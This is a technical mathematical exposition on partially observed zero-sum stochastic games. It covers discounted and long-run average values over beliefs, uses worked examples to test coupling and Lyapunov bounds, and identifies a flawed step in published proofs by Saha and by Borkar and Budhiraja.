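V is bounded, so the last term vanishes as N grows, and player 1 earns at least V(b₀). The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that player 2 can hold player 1 to V(b₀). Hence V is the value V_α and both strategies are optimal. The inequality holds even if player 2 uses the entire record, so neither player gains in the discounted game by remembering more than the current belief. If player 1's lottery is within ε of optimal in each one-stage game, the total loss is at most ε/(1−α), or at most ε in the normalised payoff.

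Player 1 still has to choose an optimal mixed action at each of infinitely many beliefs, and a belief may have many. An arbitrary choice could make μ* so irregular that the expectations above are undefined. They are well defined if μ* is measurable, which roughly means that the set of beliefs where μ* prescribes a given kind of lottery always has a well-defined probability. A measurable selection theorem guarantees that some choice of optimal actions makes μ* measurable.

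Suppose, for instance, that player 2 has no influence and player 1 earns b from the first action and 1−b from the second. The first action is optimal when b > 1/2, the second when b < 1/2, and every lottery over the two when b = 1/2. The optimal action jumps at b = 1/2, so no optimal strategy is continuous in b. But a strategy only needs to be measurable, and the rule that plays the first action when b ≥ 1/2 and the second otherwise is measurable.

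Nowak proved that if the payoff is bounded and continuous, the action sets are compact and the transition law is weakly continuous, then the value is continuous and both players have measurable stationary optimal strategies. This theorem suits beliefs well. Another of Nowak's theorems requires compactness and continuity only on player 2's side, but it gives player 1 only ε-optimal stationary strategies. It also requires the probability of every set of next states to depend continuously on player 2's action. This can fail for beliefs, because a small change in the action can shift the next belief slightly and so take the probability of one exact belief from positive to zero. Nowak notes that without any such conditions, the usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether the value of the one-stage game is a measurable function of the state.

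Because the discount factor is constant, the same belief always leads to the same remaining game, so the optimal mixed action does not depend on the date. *Zero-Sum State-Blind Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) uses the Shapley operator for finite games whose payoffs and transitions change from stage to stage. If the largest possible payoffs have a finite sum, a value still exists, but the optimal strategies depend on the stage number as well as the state.

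A finite game can also approximate the solution. Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*, replace the state and action spaces with finite grids. In a zero-sum game with a weakly continuous transition law, the equilibrium strategies of the grid game earn payoffs in the original game that approach its value as the grids get finer. When the players' interests are not strictly opposed, the result requires a stronger form of continuity, because the value functions may be discontinuous. The theorem assumes a locally compact state space. The set of beliefs has this property if there are finitely many hidden states, but not if the hidden state can be any real number.

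### When the players care about risk

So far player 1 has cared only about the expected discounted total. *Partially Observable Discrete-Time Discounted Markov Games with General Utility* (Bhabak and Saha, 2022) instead studies games in which player 1 maximises the expected utility of that total and player 2 minimises it. A concave utility function makes player 1 averse to risk. In this model both players see one part of the state, and the payoff may depend on the hidden part.

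The belief is then no longer enough. Suppose the hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2 and never changes, and that player 1, who has seen no payoffs, has earned 10 so far if the state is 1 and 1 if it is 2. Suppose also that utility is the square root of total earnings and that one undiscounted stage is left. An action that pays 1 only in state 2 raises expected utility by about 0.21, and an action that pays 1 only in state 1 raises it by about 0.08. If the past earnings were swapped, the second action would be better, although the belief would still be 1/2.

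Bhabak and Saha therefore enlarge the state to include the joint distribution of the hidden state and the accumulated payoff, together with the visible part of the state and the current discount weight αⁿ. Their equation has no stage payoff, because the utility function applies only to the total payoff. T then leaves every constant function unchanged, so it is no longer a contraction. They look instead for a solution between two bounds, the expected utilities if all future payoffs were the lowest possible and if they were the highest possible. Applying T repeatedly raises the lower bound and reduces the upper one, and both converge to the value. They prove this for concave and for convex utility functions, with payoffs between two positive constants. For a fixed number of stages, the utility function can be any continuous, strictly increasing function.

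The optimal mixed actions depend on the stage through αⁿ, even with an infinite horizon. Exponential utility is simpler because the accumulated payoff only multiplies everything that follows by a constant, so the players can ignore it. They still have to tilt the belief towards states in which player 1 has earned more, and they need the discount weight.

### The blind example solved

In the blind version of the two-state example, b is the probability of state 1 and the next belief is 0.2 + 0.6b whatever the players do. At belief b they therefore face this one-stage game:

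| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first action | 1 + b + αV_α(0.2+0.6b) | αV_α(0.2+0.6b) |
| Player 1: second action | αV_α(0.2+0.6b) | 2 − b + αV_α(0.2+0.6b) |

The continuation payoff is the same in all four entries, so it does not affect the optimal lotteries. Play is therefore myopic, meaning that the players act as if each stage were the last. Each player picks the first action with probability (2−b)/3, and the expected payoff today is (1+b)(2−b)/3. If the initial belief is 1, the probability of the first action is 1/3 at first, then 0.4, then 0.44, and it approaches 1/2.

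Let d = b − 1/2. Today's value is then 0.75 − d²/3, and the next belief is at distance 0.6d from 1/2. After n stages d² has shrunk by the factor 0.36ⁿ, so adding up the discounted stage values gives

V_α(b) = 0.75/(1−α) − d²/(3(1−0.36α)).

To check this, put the formula into the right-hand side of the Shapley equation:

0.75 − d²/3 + α [ 0.75/(1−α) − 0.36d²/(3(1−0.36α)) ].

The constant terms add up to 0.75/(1−α). The terms in d² add up to −(d²/3)(1 + 0.36α/(1−0.36α)) = −d²/(3(1−0.36α)), as required.

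For α = 0.9 the formula is 7.5 − 0.493d². The value of the game is 7.5 if the players start at b = 1/2, about 7.456 at b = 0.8 and about 7.377 if they know the initial state. When the players know the initial state, player 1's total discounted payoff is only 0.123 lower than at b = 1/2, and this difference stays below 0.131 however close α comes to 1.

In the noisy version the actions do not affect the beliefs either, so the same lotteries remain optimal. But the signals hurt player 1 because they keep pushing the belief away from 1/2, where a stage is worth most.

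Now suppose that in the blind version the state switches with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2 whenever player 1 takes the second action. The next belief after that action is exactly 1/2, where player 1 does best. The term α∫V_α(b′)q(db′|b,u,v) in the Shapley equation now depends on u. It is αV_α(1/2) in the second row of the table and still αV_α(0.2+0.6b) in the first, so the second row gains a bonus g = α[V_α(1/2) − V_α(0.2+0.6b)].

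The bonus does not depend on player 2's action, so player 1's old lottery still earns equal payoffs against both columns and remains optimal. Player 2 has to make the second row less attractive, and therefore chooses the first action with probability (2−b+g)/3. At α = 0.9 and b = 0.8, g is about 0.011, player 2's probability rises from 0.400 to 0.404, and the value of the game rises from 7.456 to 7.465.

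## Bounding the effect of the starting belief: Lyapunov conditions and coupling

In the blind example the discounted value V_α(b) grows without limit as α tends to 1, but the values from any two starting beliefs never differ by more than 0.131. Going from discounted payoffs to long-run averages requires a bound on this difference that does not depend on α. Saha derives one by comparing two copies of the hidden process. One step of the derivation is wrong, but the bound holds in every example below where it can be checked.

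### Why the difference has to stay bounded

Fix a reference belief b* and let h_α(b) = V_α(b) − V_α(b*) be the relative value function. Subtracting αV_α(b*) from both sides of the Shapley equation gives

h_α(b) + (1−α)V_α(b*) = val [ c̃(b,u,v) + α ∫ h_α(b′) q(db′|b,u,v) ].

If payoffs are at most C in absolute value, (1−α)V_α(b*) lies between −C and C. It therefore converges to some number γ along a sequence of discount factors tending to 1, and γ is the candidate for the long-run value. The equation has a useful limit only if h_α(b) also stays bounded as α tends to 1, which nothing so far guarantees. For example, suppose the hidden state never changes and player 1 earns 1 at every stage in one state and 0 in the other, whatever the players do. The discounted values for the two beliefs that are certain of the state then differ by 1/(1−α), which is 100 at α = 0.99, and the long-run average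 depends on the starting state.

Slower growth is also a problem. In Renault's game with one non-absorbing state, the normalised value from that state is below 1 by roughly √(1−α), so the long-run average is the same as in the state where player 1 earns 1 forever. But the difference in total discounted payoff between the two states grows from about 9 at α = 0.99 to 99 at α = 0.9999, and h_α has no finite limit.

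The proof therefore needs a bound on |h_α(b)| that may depend on b but not on α. Multiplying this bound by 1−α shows that every belief leads to the same γ. The bound also keeps the upper and lower limits of h_α finite, so Saha can build optimal strategies from them.

### Why theorems for observed games do not carry over

For games with a visible state, ergodic theorems supply the bound. A process is ergodic, roughly, if it forgets where it started. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2005), in *Zero-Sum Ergodic Stochastic Games*, prove such a theorem for general state spaces and for the same liminf criterion that Saha uses. They need only weakly continuous transitions, which the belief game has. Their ergodicity condition has two main parts, stated here with s for the visible state:

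- Minorisation: q(B|s,u,v) ≥ δ(s,u,v)φ(B) for every set B of next states, where φ is one fixed probability distribution. With probability at least δ(s,u,v), the next state is thus a draw from φ that does not depend on s. The worst-case δ over actions must be positive on a set of states to which φ gives positive probability.
- Drift: some function G ≥ 1 satisfies ∫G dq ≤ λG(s) + δ(s,u,v)∫G dφ, with λ < 1. Wherever δ is zero, G shrinks on average by the factor λ.

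Under these conditions, every pair of stationary strategies makes the distribution of the state converge geometrically, at least in total variation, to a single long-run distribution. The relative values are then at most a constant times G, the game has the same value from every initial state, and both players have stationary optimal strategies. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak call the ergodicity assumptions crucial and possibly "quite restrictive".

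Beliefs violate these conditions even in very simple games. In the blind example, a belief that does not start at 0.5 approaches it quickly but never reaches it, so the total variation distance between the belief's distribution and the long-run distribution, a point mass at 0.5, stays at its maximum.

The noisy example fails for a related reason. Two different beliefs strictly between 0 and 1 never lead to a common next belief. The minorisation condition can therefore hold only at a belief that one of the signals leaves unchanged, such as 0.925. Play that starts at any other belief never reaches that one, so G would have to shrink by the factor λ at every stage forever, which is impossible because G is at least 1.

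According to *Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost* (2017), drift and minorisation conditions do not hold in general for the belief process. Kara and Yüksel also call the classical conditions unsuitable for beliefs. Saha avoids the problem by imposing such conditions on the hidden state, which usually does have a smooth transition law.

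### Saha's assumptions

Besides the strictly positive, bounded and continuous density φ, Saha makes two assumptions.

Assumption A1 is a Lyapunov condition. It requires continuous functions W and ℓ ≥ 1 that exceed every level outside some compact set, a compact set K of positive λ-measure, and a constant k, such that

E[W(Xₙ₊₁) | past] − W(Xₙ) ≤ −ℓ(Xₙ) + k·1_K(Xₙ)

for every pair of strategies. Here 1_K(x) is 1 if x is in K and 0 otherwise. W works like a height above the valley floor K. Outside K it falls by at least 1 per stage on average, and if W is never negative it can fall by no more than its starting level. The expected time to reach K from x is therefore at most W(x).

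Assumption A2 is that E[W(Xₙ)]/n tends to 0 under all strategies, so the state does not drift away at a steady rate. W must also have a finite average under the starting belief, and it then has a finite average under all later beliefs.

In a finite game both assumptions hold automatically. One can take K to be the whole state space, W constant, ℓ = 1 and k = 1. Only the positivity of the density then restricts the game. On the real line A1 and A2 matter, as a system modelled on an example of Borkar and Budhiraja shows. The hidden state is a number that the players push in opposite directions:

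Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ/2 + u − v + ξ, Yₙ₊₁ = Xₙ₊₁ + ζ,

where u and v lie in [0, 1] and ξ and ζ are independent standard normal noise. Player 1 earns x, cut off at −5 and 5. Take W(x) = |x| + 1. Since |u−v| ≤ 1 and the average of |ξ| is about 0.8, the expected change in W is at most 1.8 − |x|/2. This satisfies A1 with ℓ(x) = 1 + |x|/4, K = [−11.2, 11.2] and k = 2.8. The average of |Xₙ| never exceeds its starting value plus 3.6, so A2 holds as well.

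In the density condition, η must be a probability measure, so the density is unbounded for every choice of η if λ is ordinary length. It becomes bounded if λ weights length by 1 + x² and η is the Cauchy distribution.

A Lyapunov condition allows unbounded states that earlier work excluded. For problems with one controller, Runggaldier and Stettner had assumed that the probability of moving into a set from one state is at least a fixed fraction of the probability from any other state. Borkar and Budhiraja point out that this fails for an autoregression with normal noise. If Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ/2 + ξ, with ξ standard normal, the chance of landing in [−1, 1] is about 0.68 from 0 but 0.00003 from 10, and it falls toward zero as the starting point moves farther out.

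### Two hidden chains with the same actions

Saha's Lemma 3.5 asserts that, for some constant R that does not depend on α,

|V_α(bᴬ) − V_α(bᴮ)| ≤ R [ ∫W dbᴬ + ∫W dbᴮ ]

for any two beliefs bᴬ and bᴮ with finite averages of W. The proof is a coupling, meaning that it runs two copies of the process side by side.

Suppose V_α(bᴬ) ≥ V_α(bᴮ). Let π¹ be an optimal strategy for player 1 when play starts at bᴬ, and let π² be optimal for player 2 when play starts at bᴮ. Chain A starts from bᴬ and chain B from bᴮ. At every stage both chains receive the same actions, but they move and produce signals independently of each other. Player 1 applies π¹ to the signals of chain A, and player 2 applies π² to the signals of chain B.

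Taken alone, chain A is the original game from bᴬ with an unusual opponent, who privately simulates a second system and reacts to the simulated signals. Simulating it requires only the actions, which player 2 sees, so this is a legitimate strategy. Since π¹ is optimal, player 1 earns at least V_α(bᴬ) in chain A. By the same reasoning player 1 earns at most V_α(bᴮ) in chain B, where player 2 reacts to the true signals and player 1 to simulated ones. Hence

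V_α(bᴬ) − V_α(bᴮ) ≤ E Σ αⁿ [ c(Xᴬₙ,Uₙ,Vₙ) − c(Xᴮₙ,Uₙ,Vₙ) ].

This inequality is correct. It remains to bound the right-hand side for all α at once.

Saha uses the positive density for this. Integrating φ over the observation gives the density of the next state alone, which has a minimum κ > 0 over the compact set K and the compact action sets. When both chains are in K, the next pair of states therefore lands in any set A with probability at least (κλ(K))²Θ(A), where Θ is the uniform distribution on K×K with respect to λ. This bound is a minorisation condition like the one for observed games, but for the hidden states. Saha sets δ = ½(κλ(K))².

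The next device is due to Athreya and Ney and to Nummelin, in 1978. Whenever both chains are in K, we toss a coin that lands heads with probability δ. On heads, we draw the next pair of states from Θ, regardless of the present states and actions. On tails, we draw it from the true law minus δΘ, divided by 1−δ. Averaged over the coin, the next pair has its true law, so the coin does not change the law of the process. But whenever the coin lands heads, the pair starts afresh, as if from a single state. Such a state is called an atom, and here a pseudo-atom, because the original chains need not have one.

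Let τ be the first stage at which the coin lands heads. This requires both chains to be in K at the same time, which is why ℓ has to grow without limit. If chain A is in K and chain B is not, W(Xᴬ) may rise by up to k while W(Xᴮ) falls by ℓ(Xᴮ). The sum still falls if ℓ exceeds k outside K, and one can always enlarge K until it does. In the scalar system ℓ is at least 3.8 outside K and k is 2.8, so the sum falls by at least 2 per stage until both chains are in K. Each joint visit to K gives heads with probability δ, and after tails the expected time to the next joint visit is bounded. The mean of τ is therefore at most a constant times W(x) + W(x′) when the chains start at x and x′.

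In the two-state example, κ is 0.2, K contains both states and δ is 0.08, so the mean of τ is 11.5. In the scalar system, δ is below 10⁻¹³⁰. The resulting bound is extremely large, but the argument only requires it to be finite and the same for all α.

Saha finally claims that, given everything up to τ, the states of the two chains have the same law at every later stage. If so, the payoffs after τ cancel on average, which leaves at most τ+1 stages, each contributing a difference of at most 2C, and the lemma follows.

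### The step that fails

Even when the states of the two chains have the same law, the payoffs need not be equal, because a payoff depends on the state and the actions together. Player 1 reacts to the signals of chain A, so player 1's actions carry information about the state of chain A but none about the new state of chain B. Player 2 reacts to the signals of chain B, so player 2's actions carry information only about the state of chain B. A fresh start at τ does not change this, since the players still react to different signals afterwards.

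A small game shows how large the error can be. At each stage, nature independently draws the hidden state from two equally likely values. From the second stage on, the players see a signal before acting that matches the state with probability 0.8. Player 1 earns 1 for naming the state correctly and 0 otherwise. Player 2 has only one action. All of Saha's assumptions hold, since each combination of next state and signal has a probability of 0.1 or 0.4 whatever came before.

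Player 1 should name the likelier state at the start and then follow the signal, so

V_α(b) = max(b, 1−b) + 0.8α/(1−α),

where b is the initial probability of the first state. The values from two beliefs differ by at most 0.5, as the lemma requires. Now run the two chains of the proof, both from b = 1/2. The true difference in values is zero. But from the second stage on, player 1 names the state of chain A correctly with probability 0.8 and the independent state of chain B with probability 0.5. The discounted difference between the payoff streams is 0.3α/(1−α), which is 29.7 at α = 0.99.

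The proof relies on the claim that the difference is at most the payoff accumulated up to τ. In this game δ can be as high as 0.16, which makes the mean of τ 5.25. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the stages up to and including τ contribute at most 6.25 on average, whatever α is. The claim is therefore false for every α above about 0.954. A later or better fresh start would not help, because the two states have had identical laws from the beginning. The lemma's conclusion still holds in this game, although its proof fails.

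If the actions influence the next state, even the laws of the states can differ after τ. Suppose the next state is the first state with probability 0.9 if player 1 names the current state correctly, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. The two states are initially equally likely in both chains, and player 1 follows the signal of chain A. One stage later, the first state has probability 0.82 in chain A and 0.70 in chain B.

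If the two chains merged on reaching the same state, one could feed them the same noise, so that they share all later states and signals and the later payoffs cancel exactly. But merging would invalidate the first inequality of the proof, which requires player 2 in chain A to react only to information available in that game. Player 2 would react to simulated signals until the chains meet and to the true ones from then on, and the time of this switch depends on the hidden state, which player 2 does not see. In this construction, keeping the signals independent keeps the strategies legitimate, but the payoffs then do not cancel exactly.

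Saha's argument does work in a blind game, where the signals carry no information about the state. Actions can then depend only on earlier actions and private lotteries, so after τ they have the same relation to both chains, and the payoffs cancel.

The construction also contains a smaller error that is easy to fix. Saha proves the minorisation for the states alone, but the split process removes δ times the joint law of fresh states and fresh, uninformative observations, so the remainder can be negative. In the noisy example, with η uniform on the two signals, some combinations of next states and signals have probability 0.0016, but δ = 0.08 would remove 0.005 from each. Any δ up to 0.0256 avoids this. In the scalar system, no δ works for all observations because the density tends to zero for extreme values of y, but one can restrict the fresh observations to a compact set and choose δ accordingly.

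### Borkar's one-player argument

The coupling argument comes from work on problems with a single controller. Borkar (2000), in *Average cost dynamic programming equations for controlled Markov chains with partial observations*, let the discount vanish for a class of partially observed chains and justified the limit with bounds from what he called "a simple coupling argument". According to Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPs*, he assumes that the probability that two copies of the chain under a common control have not met after n stages falls geometrically in n, uniformly over starting states and over a class of controls wider than the usual one. They consider this hard to verify because the class is wide.

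Two continuous-valued chains may never meet exactly. *Dynamic programming for ergodic control with partial observations* (Borkar, 2003) therefore uses the splitting described above, embedding the process in another that has an atom, and obtains results for states in a finite-dimensional space. Borkar and Budhiraja then proved that the discounted value functions are also equicontinuous, which turns the earlier pair of inequalities into a single equation. Saha extended the 2003 method to two players.

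Borkar and Budhiraja's version already contains the doubtful step. They state that the laws of the two states coincide after τ and infer that the costs do too, but in their construction the same control drives both chains and depends on the observations of only one. The naming game is also a counterexample to this step, since it has only one active player. If the control follows the signals of one chain, the two expected discounted costs differ by 0.3α/(1−α), although the chains have identical laws.

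Three years later, Borkar published *Dynamic programming for ergodic control of Markov chains under partial observations: a correction* (2007). In the abstract, he says he corrects a gap in the 2000 paper but does not identify the gap, which may or may not be this step. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the correction covers the continuous-state papers or extends to a second player, whose actions follow other signals in the coupling. Saha's references include the 2003 paper but not the correction. Demirci and colleagues state the 2004 theorem in their review without reservation.

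### Bounds without the coupling

Other arguments bound the differences directly through the beliefs. *A Note on Some New Results on the Ergodic Control* (Hsu and Arapostathis, 2004) discusses a condition on the optimal policy for problems with one controller and finitely many hidden states. Starting from the belief with the lowest discounted cost, the policy must lead, with probability at least ε and within a fixed number of stages, to a belief that gives every state probability at least ε.

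This works because the minimal discounted cost is a concave function of the belief. Let m and M be its lowest and highest values, and suppose that every belief after one stage gives each state probability at least ε. Any such belief is a mixture that puts weight ε on the costliest belief, so by concavity its cost is at least m + ε(M−m). If stage costs lie between 0 and C, the cheapest starting belief then satisfies

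m ≥ α [ m + ε(M−m) ].

Rearranging gives M − m ≤ (1−α)m/(αε). Since m is at most C/(1−α), the difference is at most C/(αε) for every α. In the naming game, let the cost of a wrong answer be 1. Every belief after the first stage is 0.8 or 0.2, so ε = 0.2 and the bound is 5/α. This is at least ten times the true difference, but it does not grow as α tends to 1.

The condition fails in Hsu and Arapostathis's example of a machine that is good, in need of maintenance or down. The operator can confuse the first two states but always recognises the third, so the belief never gives all three states positive probability. They prove the same result under a modified condition that this machine satisfies.

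Concavity is a feature of one-player problems, whereas the discounted value of a game need not be concave or convex in the belief. It is concave in the blind example, where the d² term is negative, and convex in the naming game, where player 1 maximises alone. A game can combine the two, so this proof does not carry over to games in general, though positive finite games have a different proof.

The method of Demirci and colleagues extends to two players more readily. They assume a compact state space and measure the distance between two beliefs by the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one into the other. With two states at distance 1, this is simply |b−b′|. Their key estimate says that if the controller takes the same action at two beliefs, the distributions of the next belief are closer together than the beliefs were, by a factor of at most

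θ = tD(3−2o)/2.

Here D is the diameter of the state space, t measures how fast the transition law changes with the state (in total variation, scaled to a maximum of 2), and o, between 0 and 1, is the overlap between the signal distributions of different states.

If θ < 1, a bound on the relative values follows from the Shapley equation. Suppose the stage payoff changes by at most c₁ per unit of distance between beliefs, and a candidate value function f changes by at most s per unit. The payoffs in the one-stage games at two nearby beliefs then differ by at most c₁ + αθs per unit of distance. The value of a game cannot change by more than its payoffs do, so Tf has the same bound. This holds for two players as well as one, with the pair (u,v) in place of the single action. Repeating the step shows that V_α changes by at most c₁/(1−αθ) per unit, which is at most c₁/(1−θ) for every α.

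In the naming game the transition law does not depend on the state, so θ = 0 and the difference in values is at most 1. In the blind version of the two-state example, θ = 0.6 and the bound is 2.5|b−b′|. In the noisy version, t = 1.2 and o = 0.4, so the formula gives 1.32, which is too large for a bound. If the state switched with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, the formula would give 0.88, which is small enough for one.

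A direct calculation gives a better bound for the noisy version. A higher belief makes the signal for state 1 more likely and also raises the next belief after either signal. The distribution of the next belief therefore moves upwards as a whole, and the distance between two such distributions is the difference between their means. This is 0.6|b−b′|, as in the blind version, so by this measure the signals do not slow the forgetting. The values from two beliefs again differ by at most 2.5|b−b′|, whatever α is.

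So the conclusion of Saha's lemma holds in both versions of the two-state game. In the scalar system, however, the hidden state ranges over the whole line, so D is infinite and the formula for θ is of no use. The argument from concavity does not apply either, because it needs finitely many states and a single player. The coupling was meant for such systems, but none of these arguments proves the bound for them unless the signals are uninformative.

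## From discounted values to a long-run value and optimal strategies

Suppose that the relative values satisfy a bound that does not depend on α:

|h_α(b)| ≤ R(1 + ∫W db) for every belief b and every α.

Both versions of the two-state game satisfy this bound, although Saha's coupling does not prove it. With finitely many hidden states, W can be constant, so the relative values are bounded by a constant. Given the bound, the vanishing discount method gives a long-run value and a pair of stationary strategies that attain it.

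### Letting the discount vanish

Let α₁, α₂, … be discount factors tending to 1 along which (1−α)V_α(b*) converges to γ. By the bound above, the limit is the same for every other belief.

The functions h_α need not converge along the same sequence. Saha therefore works with their highest and lowest limits at each belief,

h̄(b) = lim sup h_{αₙ}(b) and h̲(b) = lim inf h_{αₙ}(b),

and derives an inequality for each. Player 1's inequality is

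γ + h̄(b) ≤ max_μ min_ν [ c̃(b,μ,ν) + ∫ h̄(b′) q(db′|b,μ,ν) ],

and player 2's inequality is

γ + h̲(b) ≥ min_ν max_μ [ c̃(b,μ,ν) + ∫ h̲(b′) q(db′|b,μ,ν) ].

Player 1's inequality implies that, at every belief, player 1 has a mixed action that makes today's payoff plus the expected change in h̄ at least γ, whatever player 2 does. Similarly, player 2's inequality implies that player 2 has a mixed action that keeps today's payoff plus the expected change in h̲ at or below γ.

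The derivation of player 1's inequality at a fixed belief b goes as follows.

1. Keep only those discount factors in the sequence along which h_{αₙ}(b) tends to h̄(b).
2. Let μₙ be player 1's optimal mixed action in the discounted one-stage game at b. By the Shapley equation, every mixed action ν of player 2 satisfies h_{αₙ}(b) + (1−αₙ)V_{αₙ}(b*) ≤ c̃(b,μₙ,ν) + αₙ ∫ h_{αₙ}(b′) q(db′|b,μₙ,ν).
3. The lotteries on a compact action set form a compact set, so a further subsequence of μₙ converges to some μ.
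4. The left-hand side tends to h̄(b) + γ. On the right, the payoff tends to c̃(b,μ,ν), and the integral should have no limit above ∫ h̄(b′) q(db′|b,μ,ν).
5. Since ν was arbitrary, μ secures at least h̄(b) + γ in the one-stage game built from h̄. This is player 1's inequality.

Discarding discount factors in steps 1 and 3 is harmless because it can only lower the limsup at other beliefs. Player 2's inequality follows by reversing the players' roles. Step 4 is the delicate one, and it is easiest to judge after seeing what the inequalities imply.

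### Adding up the stages

Let μ*(b) be a mixed action that attains the maximum in player 1's inequality, chosen measurably in b. If player 1 uses μ*(Bₖ) at every stage k, then against every strategy of player 2

γ + E h̄(Bₖ) ≤ E c̃(Bₖ,Uₖ,Vₖ) + E h̄(Bₖ₊₁).

Adding these inequalities from stage 0 to stage n−1 cancels nearly all the terms in h̄. Dividing by n leaves

average payoff over n stages ≥ γ − [E h̄(Bₙ) − h̄(b₀)]/n.

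The bound on the relative values gives |E h̄(Bₙ)| ≤ R(1 + E W(Xₙ)), and assumption A2 says that E W(Xₙ)/n tends to 0. The liminf of expected averages is therefore at least γ. Similarly, if player 2 always uses a minimiser ν* from player 2's inequality, then against every strategy of player 1

average payoff over n stages ≤ γ + [h̲(b₀) − E h̲(Bₙ)]/n.

Saha's Theorem 3.8 shows that γ is the value of the belief game and that μ* and ν* are optimal stationary strategies. Theorem 3.9 extends the result to the game with the hidden state, where the players compute the belief with the filter and then apply μ* and ν* to it.

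Saha concludes only that player 2 can keep the liminf of the expected averages at or below γ, but the calculation shows that player 2 can also keep the limsup at or below γ. So the game has the same value if player 1's payoff is the limsup, and the expected averages converge to γ when both players use these strategies.

The limit γ therefore does not depend on the sequence of discount factors. Any other sequence tending to 1 has a subsequence along which the normalised discounted values converge, and by the same argument their limit is the value of the same game. So the normalised discounted value converges to γ from every starting belief as α tends to 1.

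With a single controller, one inequality is enough. *Average-Cost MDPs with Infinite State and Action Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk, 2024) treats a controller who minimises cost. The counterpart of player 2's inequality gives a policy with average cost at most γ. No policy has an average cost below γ, because a fixed policy produces one sequence of expected costs, and the limsup of its averages is at least the limsup of its normalised discounted sums. In a game, a fixed strategy of player 2 produces a different sequence for each reply by player 1. Player 1 has a good reply for every α, but that reply may change with α, so discounting alone does not give one reply that is good in the long run. Player 1's inequality gives such a reply.

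### The delicate step

By Fatou's lemma, the limsup of the averages of a sequence of functions is at most the average of their limsup, as long as one function with a finite average dominates them all. Step 4 would follow from this if the distribution of the next belief stayed fixed, but that distribution changes with μₙ. Saha cites a lemma from a textbook by Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre and does not discuss what kind of continuity the step needs.

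*Fatou's Lemma for Weakly Converging Probabilities* (2012) points out that weak convergence is not sufficient. Let fₙ(s) = min(1, ns) for s between 0 and 1. Each fₙ is continuous, and the pointwise limit f is 0 at s = 0 and 1 everywhere else. If the nth distribution puts all its weight on s = 1/n, the average of fₙ is always 1. But the distributions converge weakly to the point mass at 0, under which the average of f is 0.

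Strong continuity of the transition law would rule this out. It requires the expected value of every bounded measurable function of the next state, not just every continuous one, to depend continuously on the current state and action (*Measurized Markov Decision Processes*, 2024). The belief game can lack this property even under Saha's assumptions, since a small change in an action also shifts the next belief, and h̄ may be discontinuous there.

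The difficulty disappears when the action sets are finite. The integral in step 4 is then the finite sum

Σᵤ μₙ(u) ∫ h_{αₙ}(b′) q(db′|b,u,ν).

For each action u the distribution of the next belief is fixed, so the ordinary lemma applies, and each weight μₙ(u) converges. Assumption A1 supplies the dominating function, because it makes the expected value of W at the next stage finite. Given the bound on relative values, Saha's theorem therefore has a complete proof for finite action sets, even if the hidden state ranges over the real line. *Partially observable semi-Markov zero-sum stopping game with first-passage risk probability criterion* (2026) also assumes finite action sets, and uses them when it averages a merely measurable continuation function over the players' lotteries.

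With infinite compact action sets, one can change the function instead of the continuity assumption. Let h̄*(b) be the largest limit that h_{αₙ}(bₙ) can have when the beliefs bₙ tend to b. In the example above, the corresponding function also equals 1 at s = 0, which removes the contradiction. *Fatou's Lemma for Weakly Converging Probabilities* proves the inequality for limits of this kind, taken over n and the point together. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk use it to obtain an optimal policy for one controller under weak continuity.

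The same repair works for two players if the relative values are bounded by a constant. We choose beliefs bₙ → b with h_{αₙ}(bₙ) → h̄*(b) and repeat steps 2 to 5 with bₙ in place of b. The distributions q(·|bₙ,μₙ,ν) converge weakly to q(·|b,μ,ν), so the modified lemma gives player 1's inequality for h̄*. Player 2's inequality follows for the corresponding lowest limit, and the summation works as before. If the relative values are unbounded, we must also ensure that rare beliefs with very large relative values contribute nothing to the averages in the limit.

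### From two inequalities to one equation

One would rather have a single function h with

γ + h(b) = val [ c̃(b,u,v) + ∫ h(b′) q(db′|b,u,v) ],

the long-run counterpart of the Shapley equation. The obstacle is that the discount factors that bring h_α(b) to its highest limit may differ from one belief to the next. With countably many states, one can choose discount factors that make h_α converge at every state at once, by treating the states one after another. Beliefs are uncountable, so this fails.

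A family of functions is equicontinuous if, for each point and each tolerance, there is one neighborhood of the point on which every function in the family varies by less than the tolerance. Equicontinuity removes the obstacle because, by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a bounded equicontinuous family on a compact set contains a uniformly convergent sequence. Borkar and Budhiraja set out to prove equicontinuity for one controller on a Euclidean state space because Borkar's 2003 paper, which lacked it, had obtained only two inequalities.

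Their proof strengthens the Lyapunov condition. Besides W, they require a function Ŵ that falls on average by at least W(x) per stage outside a bounded region. This bounds the mean of τ², where τ is the time at which the two coupled chains start afresh, and not just the mean of τ. They then split the difference between the values from two beliefs at a stage M:

|V_α(b) − V_α(b′)| ≤ (largest payoff differences at stages 0 to M, added up) + K · (largest mean of the excess of τ over M).

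Here K is a constant, and "largest" means largest over all admissible controls. The bound on τ² makes the last term small for large M, whatever α is. For fixed M, the payoffs at the first M+1 stages are continuous in the starting belief, uniformly over the controls, so they are close when b and b′ are close. In the scalar system of the last section, Ŵ(x) = 4(|x|+1) meets the drift requirement with W(x) = |x|+1.

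Borkar and Budhiraja pass to the limit and obtain the single equation. They also show that the actions of any optimal stationary process must minimise its right-hand side almost surely, so this condition is necessary as well as sufficient for optimality. But the estimate above assumes that payoffs cancel after τ, which fails in the naming game, so the gap in the coupling argument also affects the equicontinuity proof.

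For two players, the Lipschitz estimate based on the work of Demirci and colleagues gives the equation without any coupling. Suppose the hidden states form a compact set, so that the beliefs do too, and V_α changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between beliefs, for every α. The functions h_α are then bounded and equicontinuous, and some sequence of them converges uniformly to a function h. The payoffs in the discounted one-stage games differ from those in the limiting game by at most

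sup |h_α − h| + (1−α) sup |h_α|,

which tends to 0. A game's value cannot change by more than its payoffs, so h satisfies the equation. Infinite action sets cause no trouble here because the convergence is uniform. The argument covers both versions of the two-state game and every game on a compact state space for which the factor θ of the last section is below 1.

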